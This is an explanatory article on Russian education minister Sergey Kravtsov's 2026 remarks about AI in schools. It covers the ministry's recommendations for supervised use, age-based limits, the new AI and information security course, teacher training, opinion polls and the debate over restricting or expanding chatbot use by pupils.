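# Russian education minister Sergey Kravtsov on AI as the key challenge for schools

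## What Kravtsov said in November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Russia's education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, said that artificial intelligence (AI) was probably the key challenge for the country's school system. He warned that pupils' uncontrolled use of AI lowers the quality of education, but said that it can help pupils who find learning hard if it is used with a clear teaching purpose. He was talking about generative AI, software such as chatbots that writes text, solves problems or makes images on request, which Russian media usually call a "neural network". Kravtsov heads the Ministry of Education, which controls what state schools teach, so his view of how AI affects pupils influences how schools let them use it.

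### The wording of 26 November

The phrase "key challenge" comes from an interview with Vesti, the news service of the state broadcaster VGTRK. The reporter Tatyana Rutkovskaya turned the interview into three short items, which Vesti published within four minutes. *Кравцов назвал ИИ ключевым вызовом в сфере образования* (Рутковская, 2026) translates as "Kravtsov named AI the key challenge in education", which sounds alarming on its own.

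Kravtsov says the key challenge is probably for AI to help the education system and solve the problems it can solve, particularly in work with children who have difficulty learning. He uses the conjunction *chtoby* ("so that"), which here introduces an aim. His word for challenge, *vyzov*, can mean a threat or a demanding task, much like the English word, but the stated aim shows that he means a task. His sentence is calmer than the headline, which omits both the aim and the word "probably".

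In a different answer, reported in Рутковская's *Кравцов* (2026, the item on degradation), Kravtsov says AI is a challenge because "on the one hand" its uncontrolled and chaotic use in schools leads to a fall in quality, "one could say, degradation" of the system. By uncontrolled use he means pupils using AI without a teacher's direction, especially to get finished answers.

About half an hour later, the state news agency RIA Novosti (РИА Новости) published nearly the same words in *Кравцов оценил угрозы и возможности применения ИИ в образовании* (2026). RIA has the minister speaking to journalists and Vesti has him giving an interview, but the two may well have recorded the same remarks. RIA's version includes his examples of children not doing their homework or tests and copying with the help of AI. The example of tests is more surprising, because the Russian word he used, *kontrolnye*,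 normally means written tests that pupils take in the classroom with the teacher present.

Kravtsov used the verb *vedyot* ("leads") in both quotations, but the editors varied the wording. Vesti used "may lead" in the headline and "leads" in the opening sentence. RIA used "will lead" in the headline and "may lead" in the first line, and a summary written by the agency's own AI also used "may".

"May lead", "will lead" and "leads" are different claims. A handful of badly run classrooms would be enough to make "may lead" true, while "will lead" is a forecast. "Leads" asserts a general pattern that holds now, wherever use is uncontrolled. In the Vesti version, Kravtsov strengthens this with "we see", which implies that somebody has observed the fall, but he does not say who or where. It is fairest to hold him to the quoted verb. He states firmly that quality falls, and his "one could say" qualifies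 only the word "degradation". RIA's quotation does not include that qualification.

Both outlets are state-owned, since Vesti's publisher, VGTRK, and RIA Novosti's founder, Rossiya Segodnya, are federal state enterprises. The outlets are good sources for the minister's words, especially since their quotations agree so closely, but not for an independent assessment of his policy. Their November items on these remarks quote only Kravtsov, and no reporter presses him for the figures behind "we see".

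### Finished answers and graded help

Suppose a teacher asks how a shop's final price compares with the original if the shop cuts the price by 20 per cent and then raises the new price by 20 per cent. Many pupils will answer that the two are the same. A pupil who types the question into a chatbot, or photographs it, gets the right answer in seconds. The final price is 4 per cent lower, because 0.8 times 1.2 is 0.96. The chatbot will also show the working, in the style of a twelve-year-old if asked. It generates its reply piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text so far, based on patterns learned from an enormous amount of writing. This process works the same way whether or not the pupil has tried the problem first.

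Someone can instead instruct the same software to withhold the answer and ask the pupil what 20 per cent of the reduced price would be, then offer an easier problem if the pupil is stuck and a harder one if not. Software set up to give hints, questions and graded exercises like this is an AI tutor.

Kravtsov's example of good use comes close to this idea, though he did not use that term. In *Кравцов* (2026), Рутковская's item on pupils who struggle, he says AI can help children who find a particular topic hard by giving them varied tasks at different levels and presenting the material in other forms, including interactive ones. This is to come on top of ordinary lessons. He calls such use "pedagogically justified", meaning that it supplements the teacher and serves a stated learning aim.

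Kravtsov's phrase *trudnosti v obuchenii* ("learning difficulties") covers anyone who is having trouble learning, though in Britain the English phrase often suggests a diagnosis. His own example is a pupil who cannot grasp one topic. Russian education law has a separate category, "limited health capacities", for pupils with an officially confirmed disability or developmental condition, and he did not mention it. His claim therefore applies to most children on some topic or other, including a child who missed two weeks of lessons on fractions because of flu.

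He also attached conditions, saying that quality and motivation will rise if AI acts as an assistant, lets children master topics without skipping any, builds basic knowledge and does not halt the development of their thinking. These conditions make the claim hard to dispute, because a tool that builds knowledge and leaves thinking intact will improve education almost by definition. The word "justified" has the same weakness, since one can always decide afterwards that the uses which failed were not justified. To test the claim, someone would have to specify in advance which uses count, such as hints without answers for half an hour a week under a teacher's supervision, and then check what pupils learn.

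### How the message developed

Kravtsov's emphasis was different eight weeks earlier. On 2 October, at a meeting of the All-Russian Expert Pedagogical Council, part of a forum for class teachers, someone asked him what to expect from AI. He replied that the main teaching challenge is to preserve the child's independent thinking.

The ministry's press service published an account of the meeting, and two outlets summarized one point in it differently. According to Lenta.ru's *В Минпросвещения рассказали о главном педагогическом вызове* (2026), Kravtsov wants teachers to assess pupils' reasoning and own conclusions instead of the finished answer. According to *Кравцов назвал главный педагогический вызов при внедрении ИИ в школах* (2026), from Tatarstan's news agency Татар-информ, he wants them to assess the reasoning as well as the answer, including the ability to check information and argue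 for a conclusion. A correct answer copied from a chatbot would earn some credit under the second version but none under the first.

At the same meeting, he said that teachers should check AI-made material for content and method before using it in a lesson, and that the decision to bring AI into schools should depend on whether it benefits learning and lightens the workload, according to Lenta.ru. Татар-информ adds that teachers should learn to use AI as part of their professional development, with clear tools and support. Neither account mentions degradation or pupils who struggle.

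By 20 November Kravtsov was calling AI a "big challenge" for the education system as a whole. He told Vesti in another interview that practically all pupils use it to some degree, and that many of them in effect no longer do their homework because they take ready-made answers. *Кравцов назвал искусственный интеллект большим вызовом для образования* (Верпета, 2026) quotes him supporting "practically all" with an open lesson he had given with German Gref, the head of the state-controlled bank Sber. They asked the pupils, in grades 5 to 7, whether they used AI, and nearly all did. He may well be right about the country, but one lesson led by a minister and a famous banker is thin evidence. In the same interview he also mentioned the risks of American models, falling quality in countries that do not regulate AI, and a new school course about AI and information security.

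That day he also came out against abolishing homework. According to Москва 24's *Кравцов* (2026), he argued that homework repeats and consolidates what the class covered in the lesson. This helps explain why copied homework bothers him so much. A pupil who hands in a chatbot's work has skipped the repetition, but the teacher sees a completed exercise and may conclude that the class is ready to move on. Ведомости's *Кравцов выступил против отмены домашних заданий в школах* (2026) reports that both dropping homework and doing it with AI may harm the quality of education.

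On 20 November Kravtsov also spoke about teachers. According to the headline of Захарова (2026), *Кравцов заявил, что искусственный интеллект не сможет заменить учителей*, he said that AI will not be able to replace them. The article does not quote him saying this and only paraphrases him as saying that the teacher's role will keep growing. His quoted remarks are about the purpose of school. He wants school-leavers to have broad horizons, beyond the subjects of the final state exam, and he wants schools and parents together to bring up children to be honest, decent and attached to their country. He thinks those tasks will stay the same however far AI advances.

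Within a week, Kravtsov went from calling AI a "big" challenge to calling it the "key" one, and he coupled his talk of degradation with an offer of help for pupils who struggle. But two days after the Vesti interview, Приемская (2026), in *Интеллект как искусство*, a feature in the newspaper Izvestia, summed up his warning in much weaker terms, writing that uncontrolled use may have a negative effect on pupils' results. An interview with the state-funded channel RT came between the two. It was mostly about exams and marks for behaviour, but he spoke of AI with some pride, telling Алексеева (2026), in *«Дополнительные экзамены в 11-м классе могут быть избыточными»*, that Russia was among the first countries to begin teaching about AI at school.

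### The minister and the schools

Kravtsov was born in Moscow in 1974. He trained as a mathematics and computer science teacher and taught mathematics at a Moscow school in the mid-1990s. His first thesis, from 1999, was about using multimedia technology to teach mathematics to pupils who lag behind. For more than 25 years, then, he has held, or at least studied, the idea that a computer can help a struggling child.

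He spent much of his later career in testing. In 2008 he became director of the Federal Testing Centre, which was then developing the procedure for the state exam. He ran Rosobrnadzor, the federal agency that supervises education, from August 2013 until he became minister in January 2020. He also helped design "Important Conversations", school lessons that present patriotism, national values and world events from the government's point of view. Ukraine imposed sanctions on him in 2022, and the United Kingdom did so in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children.

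Kravtsov's ministry was created in 2018, when the government split an older ministry in two. It oversees schools, their accreditation and vocational colleges, and it controls the curriculum. A separate ministry is responsible for universities. Kravtsov told President Vladimir Putin in March 2026 that a national education strategy was in its final stage of preparation, according to MGPPU's *Work on Preparing the Strategy for the Development of the Education System* (2026).

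After grade 9, Russian pupils either stay at school for grades 10 and 11 or leave for a vocational college. Kravtsov calls every child's right to enter grade 10 "absolute", but the colleges are popular. He told Alekseeva that they have 4 million students and that their intake has grown from 900,000 to 1.4 million.

Those who stay on finish with the Unified State Exam (EGE, from its Russian initials), which is both the school-leaving exam and the main route into university. Candidates sit it under supervision and without their phones. A pupil can get decent marks for years with a chatbot's help on homework, but must then take the EGE without one. If copying does reduce how much pupils learn, EGE results are one place where the effect ought to show.

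### How to test such a claim

Kravtsov says "we see", but watching pupils will not show whether copying from chatbots harms them. If those who copy do worse in exams, the copying may have harmed them, or they may have copied because they were already behind.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, give one group the treatment and compare the results later. Because the assignment is random, the groups should start out much alike, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment if it is larger than chance would produce.

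In a hypothetical trial, 200 pupils are split at random into two equal groups. For a term, one group may use a chatbot for mathematics homework and the other may not, and then everyone sits the same test without AI. The chatbot group averages 57 points and the other group 60. To judge how large this difference is, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. The result is called the effect size. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the effect size is −3/15, or −0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average pupil in the chatbot group would rank at about the 42nd percentile of the other group, rather than the 50th.

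The size of the trial also matters. With 100 pupils in each group, chance in how pupils are assigned typically shifts the difference by about two points either way, so a three-point gap is weak evidence of a real effect. With 1,000 in each group, chance typically shifts it by about 0.7 points, and a three-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

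## The ministry's policy of supervised use

Good trials take time, and pupils are already using chatbots. The Ministry of Education has meanwhile settled on supervised use, under which pupils may use AI for schoolwork if a teacher agrees and the purpose suits their age. In September 2026 the ministry issued methodological recommendations for teachers. It is also introducing a course for pupils, "Artificial Intelligence and Information Security", and offering AI training to more than 250,000 teachers.

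### The case for putting the teacher in charge

Life.ru's *Нейросеть на уроках, но не вместо знаний* (2026) quotes the ministry's summary of its position, which is that digital technology should help teachers without replacing them and help pupils understand their material more deeply instead of doing their assignments for them.

One argument for this is that pupils need basic knowledge to use a chatbot well. Chatbots make mistakes, and *Критическое мышление, безопасность, ответственность* (Агранович, 2026), an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports the ministry's warning that nobody should treat their output as unconditionally reliable. Suppose a chatbot gets the problem about the shop's prices wrong and tells a pupil that the two are the same. A pupil who understands percentages might notice the error, but one who has always left percentages to the chatbot will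 probably copy it. Checking an answer takes much of the same knowledge as working it out, so even a child who will use AI throughout working life needs to learn the basics first.

Whether AI helps also depends on the purpose of the task, which the teacher knows best. If a class is learning how to plan an essay, a pupil who asks a chatbot for a plan misses the practice. If the class is learning about Napoleon's invasion of Russia and the plan only serves to arrange the facts, the same request may do little harm. The chatbot normally has only the pupil's message to work from, and officials in Moscow could not write a rule for every exercise in some 40,000 schools.

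Under the ministry's policy, the teacher always makes the final decision about using AI and is responsible for the consequences. Parents therefore know whom to ask if a worksheet contains a false date. They would not know this if the school had handed the class over to software.

A ban would rule out uses that the ministry considers valuable, though it would be simpler. Teachers may use AI to adapt materials to different levels, including for children with officially confirmed disabilities, and to notice early that a pupil is falling behind. This is close to the help for struggling pupils that Kravtsov described in November. A ban would also leave pupils to learn about chatbots on their own. Artyom Lapyshov, a computer science teacher in the town of Balakovo, says children master the software instantly but often use it uncritically. He told Агранович, for *Когда в школах появится новый обязательный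 курс по ИИ* (2026), that the school's main job is to teach them to use it competently and safely.

Supervising AI use is a lot of work for teachers. A teacher with five classes of thirty pupils has to decide when AI suits each task, check its output, explain the risks to pupils and keep parents informed. Permission also matters most where the teacher can see the pupil, and whether any rule can govern how a child uses a phone at home is a separate question. The argument explains why a teacher should supervise AI use, but it doesn't include any measurement of how much pupils learn under supervision.

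### What pupils may do at each age

In grades 1 to 4, when children are roughly 7 to 10 years old, pupils may use AI only with the teacher's help.

In grades 5 to 9, the teacher may allow pupils to use AI for particular purposes. The ministry's list, quoted in РИА Новости's *В Минпросвещения рассказали, как школьники смогут использовать ИИ* (2026), covers finding information and putting it in rough initial order, getting extra explanations of difficult concepts, turning material into pictures or diagrams, quick modelling, and testing hypotheses. For example, a grade 8 pupil who suspects that doubling the resistance in a circuit halves the current could ask AI to build a simple simulation to test this.

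Pupils in grades 10 and 11 may do all of this and may also use AI in projects and research. The ministry's examples are analysing large sets of data, building predictive models, automating calculations and making visual material to present the results. For example, a pupil might use AI to fit a trend line to forty years of local temperature records, then explain why next winter could still be unusually cold. According to RIA, all pupils in grades 5 to 11 need the teacher's consent.

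These age limits follow the stages of Russian schooling: primary (grades 1 to 4), basic (5 to 9) and upper secondary (10 and 11). They are easy to remember and administer, but also rather blunt, since a child gains the right to ask for AI between grades 4 and 5 regardless of ability.

Other limits depend on the task. According to Илюхин (2026), in *Стало известно, с какого класса школьникам разрешат использовать ИИ*, pupils may not use AI in interim or final assessment, or in any task where they must personally show that they have learned what the programme requires. Interim assessment is the school's own check on a pupil's progress, often at the end of the year. Final assessment means the state exams after grades 9 and 11. Ordinary classroom tests are neither, but they do require pupils to show what they have learned, and the ministry's press service named them when it described the ban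 two weeks later. The copying in tests that Kravtsov complained about in November was therefore already against his ministry's guidance.

A teacher may also exclude AI from tasks that develop analysis, argument or creative thinking, if it could get in the way of the learning aim. This applies to homework as well as lessons, according to Третьяк (2026), in *ИИ в школе*, a report on the news site Regions.ru. Most literature and history homework exercises at least one of those skills, as does much mathematics homework, so one teacher could use the guidance to defend banning AI from all homework and another could use it to defend allowing AI twice a week.

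### One essay in three grades

Teachers in grades 4, 7 and 10 might all set the same homework, asking pupils to choose a character from a book they have read in class and write a page arguing whether that character acted honourably.

A grade 4 pupil writes the page without AI. The teacher may still use AI in the lesson, for instance by generating a portrait of the character and asking the class which details contradict the book. The ministry suggests such portraits for literature lessons, along with AI readings of short passages that pupils can use to practise reading aloud.

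In grade 7 the class might be reading Gogol's *Taras Bulba*, in which a Cossack father kills his son for going over to the enemy. With permission, a pupil may use AI to find out who the Cossacks were, or to get another explanation of a term that the textbook explains badly. The pupil might also write that Taras acted honourably by his own code, then ask AI for the passages that count most strongly against that view. This seems to count as testing a hypothesis, though a strict teacher could disagree. The teacher may also tell the class to do all of the work without AI, because the essay is meant to teach pupils to argue.

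The grade 10 pupil can do almost nothing more with AI on a one-page essay than a younger pupil can, because the extra permissions in the upper grades are for projects and research. Those permissions would apply if the teacher turned the task into a project on how nineteenth-century novelists wrote about honour. The pupil could then have AI search twenty novels for the word "honour", count how often narrators and characters use it, and draw a chart, but would still have to interpret the chart.

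If any of the three teachers sets the essay as a test, pupils may not use AI for it. None of the pupils may hand in a page written entirely by AI, because the guidance prohibits presenting a wholly generated text, solution, presentation or project as one's own.

The word "wholly" leaves a gap. A pupil might write the first and last paragraphs and take the three in between from a chatbot, or might have a chatbot write everything and then change every fourth sentence. Neither text is wholly generated, but both pupils have avoided most of the work. Teachers can close the gap by saying in advance what help they will accept, but then each teacher sets the rule, and it may differ from one classroom to the next.

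### What teachers may do

The guidance gives teachers more freedom than pupils. According to Куницына (2026), in *Минпросвещения дало рекомендации об использовании в школах нейросетей*, teachers may use AI to write lesson notes, exercises, tests and presentations, make diagrams and videos, track pupils' progress, keep electronic registers and draft reports. They may also ask it for advice on settling conflicts at school.

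In one lesson the ministry suggests, the teacher shows the class a chatbot's answer and asks pupils to find the mistake, check the reasoning and justify the correct solution themselves. The exercise shows pupils that a fluent explanation can be false, and it requires basic knowledge. If the teacher used the wrong answer about the shop's prices, for example, pupils would need to understand percentages to correct it.

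Before using AI-made material, a teacher must check its facts, teaching method, fit with the federal standard and the school programme, and suitability for the children's age. Olga Khlytina, who heads an institute for history, humanities and social education at a teacher-training university, adds in the report by Третьяк that the material must also accord with Russia's "spiritual and moral values". Teachers should label such material "Created with the help of AI" and should not present AI text as their own without disclosing its origin and reworking it. Accounts of the guidance mention no similar label for pupils, although one would help with essays partly written by AI.

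Under the privacy rules, teachers should not upload personal data about pupils, parents or staff, nor marks, character references, pupils' work or internal school documents. Uploading anything that could identify a child requires separate consent from the parents, and the consent request must state the risks. If a service runs on an outside company's servers, the teacher must make the information anonymous first, according to the radio station Говорит Москва's *Минпросвещения направило школам рекомендации по использованию ИИ* (2026).

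Some of the uses that the ministry encourages are hard to reconcile with these rules. A teacher who wants AI to spot pupils in difficulty has to give it marks or written work, and both are on the list of things not to upload. Most AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, also need a copy of the pupil's essay. Teachers may use them, though the teacher still decides the mark. Removing names would solve part of the problem. It may also help that the ministry prefers Russian AI models and state education systems, where it has more control over the data. It plans to present a Russian-built model for schools by the end of this school year.

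### Whether the guidance binds schools

*ИИ в школе* (2026), from the teachers' newspaper Учительская газета, reports that the ministry sent the regions the document, whose full title translates as "Methodological Recommendations for Teaching Staff of General Education Organisations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Activity". News of the document first appeared on 12 September, and the ministry publicised it two weeks later.

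Reporters differed on how strict the ministry's policy was. Илюхин wrote that the ministry does "not recommend" independent use of AI in grades 1 to 4, while Третьяк wrote that primary pupils are forbidden to use AI services. Куницына described a document that regulates the use of AI and sets limits and prohibitions, but she wrote that the ministry advises teachers against uploading personal data, while Агранович wrote that they must not upload it.

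"Recommend" is closer to the legal position. A Russian ministry normally creates binding rules by issuing an order and registering it with the Ministry of Justice, whereas methodological recommendations are official advice. This fits Kravtsov's own description, in which he said that teachers need points of orientation and that the ministry was putting the emphasis where it belongs. A teacher who let a class of nine-year-olds use a chatbot unaided would go against the ministry's advice, but that alone would not break the law.

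Some of the advice repeats duties that are already binding under Russia's personal data law and the rules for state exams. A school can also make the recommendations binding on its pupils and staff by writing them into its internal regulations. Many head teachers are likely to treat a ministry document as more than a suggestion, since the state funds and inspects their schools.

The obligation will be firmer for the oldest pupils. The ministry has included skills in using AI among the general outcomes of the revised standard for upper secondary school, according to INFOX.ru's *В школах для 5–11-х классов появится внеурочный курс по ИИ* (2026). Илюхин reports that a new standard for grades 10 and 11 takes effect on 1 September 2027. Because schools have to meet federal standards, they will find it hard to keep AI away from their older pupils altogether from that date, however cautious their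 teachers are.

### The course on AI and information security

The recommendations tell teachers what to allow, and the new course is for pupils in grades 5 to 11. It covers how AI works and what people use it for in science, medicine, education and industry. It also covers internet fraud and other online dangers.

Maksim Kostenko, who heads the Lednev Institute and advises the ministry, described the course content in more detail in a report by Крачун (2026), *Чему научат на курсе по ИИ и информационной безопасности*. Pupils will learn how neural networks developed and what Russian researchers have achieved. They will learn to recognise deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI) and to protect their personal data. The course will also cover critical thinking and the law and ethics of using AI.

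The lessons take half an hour a week in grades 5 and 6 and one hour a week in grades 7 to 11, according to Карымова (2026), in *Минпросвещения определило объем внеурочных занятий по ИИ в школах*. Russian schools usually plan for a year of 34 teaching weeks, which gives 17 hours a year in grades 5 and 6 and 34 hours a year in grades 7 to 11.

| Grades | Hours a week | Hours a year | Years | Total hours |
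|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 17 | 2 | 34 |
| 7 to 11 | 1 | 34 | 5 | 170 |
| All seven years | | | 7 | 204 |

A school year one week shorter or longer would change the total by six hours. If an "hour" here means a 45-minute lesson, as it usually does in Russian curricula, 204 hours equal 153 clock hours. Pupils who leave for a vocational college after grade 9 would receive 136 of the 204. No pupil will receive the full amount until 2034, when children who start grade 5 in September 2027 finish grade 11.

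This is a substantial amount of time for a new course, but fraud, deepfakes and the history of neural networks will take up part of it. The policy depends on pupils learning to question a chatbot's answers, and the published descriptions do not show how many hours go to that. Even pupils who know that chatbots make mistakes will need some chemistry to find one in a chemistry answer.

### When the course starts and what "compulsory" means

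Officials and newspapers have given three starting dates for the course. On 9 October, at a technology forum in Innopolis, a town in Tatarstan, Kravtsov said that 1,000 schools would try it from November, when the second quarter of the school year begins, and that it would be compulsory for grades 5 to 11 in all schools from the following September (РИА Новости, *В программе для 5-11 классов появится новый обязательный курс*, 2026). The next day Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing the ministry, reported that all schools would begin in January 2027.

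Kostenko said that pupils would take an introductory form of the course until the end of the 2026/27 school year, to prepare them for deeper study later. The different dates therefore most likely refer to three stages: a trial in 1,000 schools from November 2026, an introductory version everywhere from January 2027 and the full, compulsory course from September 2027. On 27 November the local news site Samaratoday.ru reported in *В школах Самарской области начались занятия по курсу «ИИ и информационная безопасность»* (2026) that pupils in the Samara region, on the Volga, had started the course.

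This timetable leaves about eight teaching weeks for the trial, between the start of November and the New Year holiday. A pilot class in grade 5 therefore gets roughly four hours of the course before every other school begins, and a class in grade 9 gets eight. That is long enough to reveal boring videos or confusing worksheets, but about 39,000 schools will start the course before anyone could know whether pupils who take it copy less from chatbots.

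Kravtsov's use of the word "compulsory" also caused confusion. INFOX.ru pointed out that his ministry announced an extracurricular course the same day and did not call it a compulsory subject. But the article's photo caption credits Kravtsov with saying that the new subject will be compulsory.

Russian schools must provide extracurricular activities as part of their programme, so an extracurricular course can still appear in every school's timetable. The ministry compares this course with the weekly "Important Conversations", which have the same status. Schools normally do not give marks or exams for such lessons. It is less clear whether pupils may skip them, and parents and officials have argued about this in the case of "Important Conversations" since those lessons began in 2022.

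Kravtsov spoke of a compulsory course "for all schools", which most naturally means that every school will have to run it, though he may also mean that every pupil must attend. Nothing in the announcements suggests that pupils will have to pass it, so a pupil could attend all 204 hours without anyone checking what they had learned.

### Training the teachers

Teachers need to understand AI to supervise its use. More than 250,000 teachers can take the federal training programme "Artificial Intelligence in the Teacher's Work" during the 2026/27 school year. The Ministry of Education runs it with the Ministry of Digital Development and the State University of Education. Teachers apply through Gosuslugi, the government's website for public services.

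Specialists at Yandex, the Russian technology company, wrote the course content. They know the technology well, and few education officials could have produced such a course quickly. But Yandex also develops AI models and has an interest in teachers getting used to them, particularly when the ministry tells schools to prefer Russian ones. Teachers need to hear about the weaknesses of Russian models as frankly as about those of ChatGPT, and Yandex is not the obvious choice to teach that.

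The figure of 250,000 is the number of places on the course. Russia has a little over a million school teachers, so even if every place is filled, about three-quarters of them will not receive this training in the year the course reaches all schools. The ministry's October announcement, as Агранович reports it, gives neither the length of the programme nor the number of teachers who have finished it. The length matters because an afternoon of online videos and a month of supervised practice could both lead to the same certificate.

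According to Samaratoday.ru, more than 5,000 teachers in the Samara region have completed training "in this area", though that figure may include other courses. The region has about 2 per cent of Russia's population, and 2 per cent of the 250,000 places is 5,000, so Samara may have filled its share by late November. The article links to the regional governor's social media channel and does not report what new skills the teachers gained.

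## Those who want less AI in schoolwork and those who want more

Some opponents of the ministry's policy of supervised use want children to do their schoolwork without AI, at least until they are older, because they think pupils learn by practising. Others want schools to build lessons and homework around chatbots, which most teenagers already use. Many Russians support restrictions, but only about one Russian teacher in six wants a ban.

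### What Russians tell pollsters

About 46% of Russians would not let children use AI for school assignments, and another 30% would allow it only in some subjects, according to the state-owned pollster VTsIOM (Львова, *Эксперты назвали причину опасений родителей по поводу использования ИИ в учебе*, Izvestia, 11 September 2026). At most 24% would allow it in every subject, and some of them probably had no opinion. The ministry's guidance, which lets teachers permit AI in any subject from grade 5, is therefore more liberal than nearly half the public would like.

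In an October poll, by contrast, most Russians said they would leave at least some of the work of helping a child with schoolwork to AI, and only one in five would not, according to Прайм's *Опрос показал, сколько россиян готовы доверить обучение ИИ* (2026). The two results may not conflict, because VTsIOM's figure concerns doing assignments and the later one concerns help. A parent who would never let a chatbot write a child's essay may be glad to have it explain fractions. Kravtsov makes much the same distinction between copying and help.

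The news site KP.RU surveyed 400 of its followers on social media and messaging apps and found that 43% let their children use AI for study and 27% forbid it, according to RuNews24.ru's *43% родителей разрешают детям нейросети для учёбы, а 27% — запрещают* (2026). Another 22% do not know how their child prepares for lessons and care only that the marks are good. The site's followers are a poor sample of Russian parents, but the 22% figure suggests that some parents would not notice if a chatbot did their child's schoolwork.

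Russians support teaching schoolchildren about AI more than using it in lessons. РИА Новости's *Более половины россиян считают, что ИИ стоит изучать в школе* (2026) reports a finding by the job site Avito Rabota that more than 60% of Russians want schools to teach about AI. Roughly 30% of everyone asked want it to be a separate subject. CNews' *79% родителей за обучение ИИ уже в школьном возрасте* (2026) puts the figure for parents at 79%, but one of the two companies behind that poll was Skillbox Kids, an online school that sells courses to parents.

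General dislike of AI does not seem to explain the 46%. VTsIOM found, in *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)*, that Russians are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. People in both countries set similar limits on where they would accept it and are more reluctant in areas they consider sensitive, which may well include their children's education.

### The case for restriction

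Teachers have mixed feelings about AI. The Lednev Institute, whose head advises the ministry, surveyed 908 teachers of grades 1 to 11 in towns and villages. *Каждый шестой российский учитель выступил против использования ИИ в школах* (Кондратьева, 2026) reports that 17% want a ban, 51% fear that AI may reduce children's cognitive abilities, and almost half doubt that its answers are reliable. Yet 61% have a positive view of AI overall, so at least 12% must hold that view while also fearing for children's cognitive abilities.

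That combination makes sense. Teachers most often name saving time as an advantage of AI (63%). A teacher who has written a hundred tests loses little by letting a chatbot draft the next one. A pupil who has written three essays also saves time by letting a chatbot write the fourth, but misses the practice that the homework was meant to provide.

Anton Nemkin, a member of the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, says that homework done with AI may look better while the pupil learns less, as Крачун reports in *Готовый ответ за секунды может сыграть против школьника* (2026). He also worries that a child who always asks AI first may lose the ability to work at a problem for long. This second harm would be more serious, because a pupil can learn a missed topic in a week but may need much longer to regain persistence.

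Nemkin nevertheless opposes a complete ban because he thinks children need to master these tools. He wants pupils to do the exercise themselves and only then use AI to check their reasoning or explain the topic in another way. He advises parents to set rules instead of constantly monitoring what their children type. For example, a child should not copy finished answers and should be able to explain AI's output in their own words. His main test is whether the child can still do similar work without AI.

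Natalia Kopytova, who runs the school Skolka, told Алексеева in *«Заменить педагога технологии не смогут»* (2026) that people remember information less well when they know they can look it up. She cited an experiment that the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published in 2011. But people still need knowledge of their own to check a chatbot's answers, and Kopytova thinks that this knowledge is declining. She points out that the average reading score of 15-year-olds in OECD countries fell from 489 to 461 in ten years. Chatbots cannot have caused all of that fall, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Kopytova favours supervised use, but someone who wants restriction could accept her points about knowledge and conclude that children should acquire it before using AI.

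Supporters of restriction can add that younger children lose little by waiting. A pupil who first uses a chatbot at 15 will probably learn the basics within weeks, but one who still can't write a clear paragraph at that age has much more to catch up on. Today's chatbots will also be out of date by the time a ten-year-old starts work. Kopytova would object that pressing the button is easy but asking good questions and checking the answers takes skill. But much of that skill is subject knowledge, which pupils can gain without AI. The argument is weaker for children who are already behind, because they would lose the most by waiting if an AI tutor could help them catch up.

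New York City, the largest school district in the US, has banned AI in class for the 2026/27 school year from kindergarten to grade 8, up to about age 14, according to IFS's *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*. The district also limits daily screen time in those grades and blocks companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, for pupils of every age. In Russia, a 12-year-old may use AI for schoolwork with a teacher's permission.

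The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, found that 75% of parents support pausing AI in schools and 25% oppose it. The figures add up to 100%, so the institute probably didn't let parents answer "undecided", and some of the support may be weak.

The shortage of strong evidence is a better argument for a pause than the poll is. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review of more than 800 papers on AI in school education, found strong causal evidence in only 20. None of those 20 tested pupils in American schools. A district that does not know whether a tool harms children can reasonably keep it out for a year and then reconsider. But a pause in school does not stop pupils from using chatbots at home, where they do the homework that worries Nemkin.

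### The case for wide adoption

Dmitry Kokarev, who heads a department for digital technology in education at a teacher-training institute in Kirov, calls neural networks the new calculators for working with information. In his 2026 presentation *Нейросети на службе знаний* ("Neural networks in the service of knowledge"), he recalls the fear in 1985 that pocket calculators would leave children unable to do sums in their heads. He argues that calculators did not abolish mathematics, and that they freed time for less routine problems.

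The comparison is a useful warning against panic, but a calculator does much less of the pupil's work than a chatbot. In the problem about the shop's prices, the pupil has to work out that 0.8 and 1.2 are the numbers to multiply before a calculator can help. A chatbot does that step too, and it is the step the exercise is meant to teach. Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, and Russia's state exam in mathematics has traditionally not allowed calculators. Their history therefore supports letting pupils use a tool after they have learned to manage without it, which is close to what Nemkin recommends.

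Kokarev's argument against bans is stronger. He says that if adults forbid a device, the child uses it in secret and the adults lose control. A ban also gives the child a reason to practise deceiving them. A pupil who is forbidden to use a chatbot at all can hardly ask a teacher whether its explanation of photosynthesis is correct.

An association that organises student olympiads (academic competitions) surveyed 600 pupils aged 14 and 15 online between February and April 2026. It found that 78% use AI and put the share who use it for study at 71%, according to www1.ru (2026). The association concludes that schools and colleges should change their programmes. A supporter of restriction could read the same figures as a measure of how much practice teenagers are already missing.

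Changing the programme could mean changing homework so that copying no longer works. Kopytova says pupils should learn to set AI a task, check its answer against other sources and explain which parts they did themselves. A history teacher might let pupils use a chatbot to write a page on why Napoleon retreated from Moscow. In the next lesson, each pupil would defend one sentence from the page and explain how they had checked it. A pupil who had only copied the page would soon get stuck. But at three minutes each, a class of thirty would need 90 minutes, or two lessons. The teacher could instead question five pupils chosen at random, which would take 15 minutes and still give everyone a reason to prepare.

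Some Russian academics also want schools to adopt AI faster, but with better evidence. HSE University, one of the country's leading universities, has published a call for teachers and institutions to work actively on integrating AI, to reduce its risks and get the most from it. The university's academic supervisor wants researchers to develop practical teaching methods, prove that they work, and study the long-term effects.

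Several of the organisations that would benefit from wide adoption sell AI, including Sber and Yandex. Both already have a foothold in school policy, as Sber's head gave an open lesson with Kravtsov and Yandex took part in the training course for teachers. Figures from companies also need care. CNews' *Опрос «Просвета»* (2026) reports a commercial poll in which 63.9% of teachers and other education specialists use AI regularly, while the Lednev Institute's figure for teachers is 20%. The commercial poll included people who do not teach, which may explain some of the gap.

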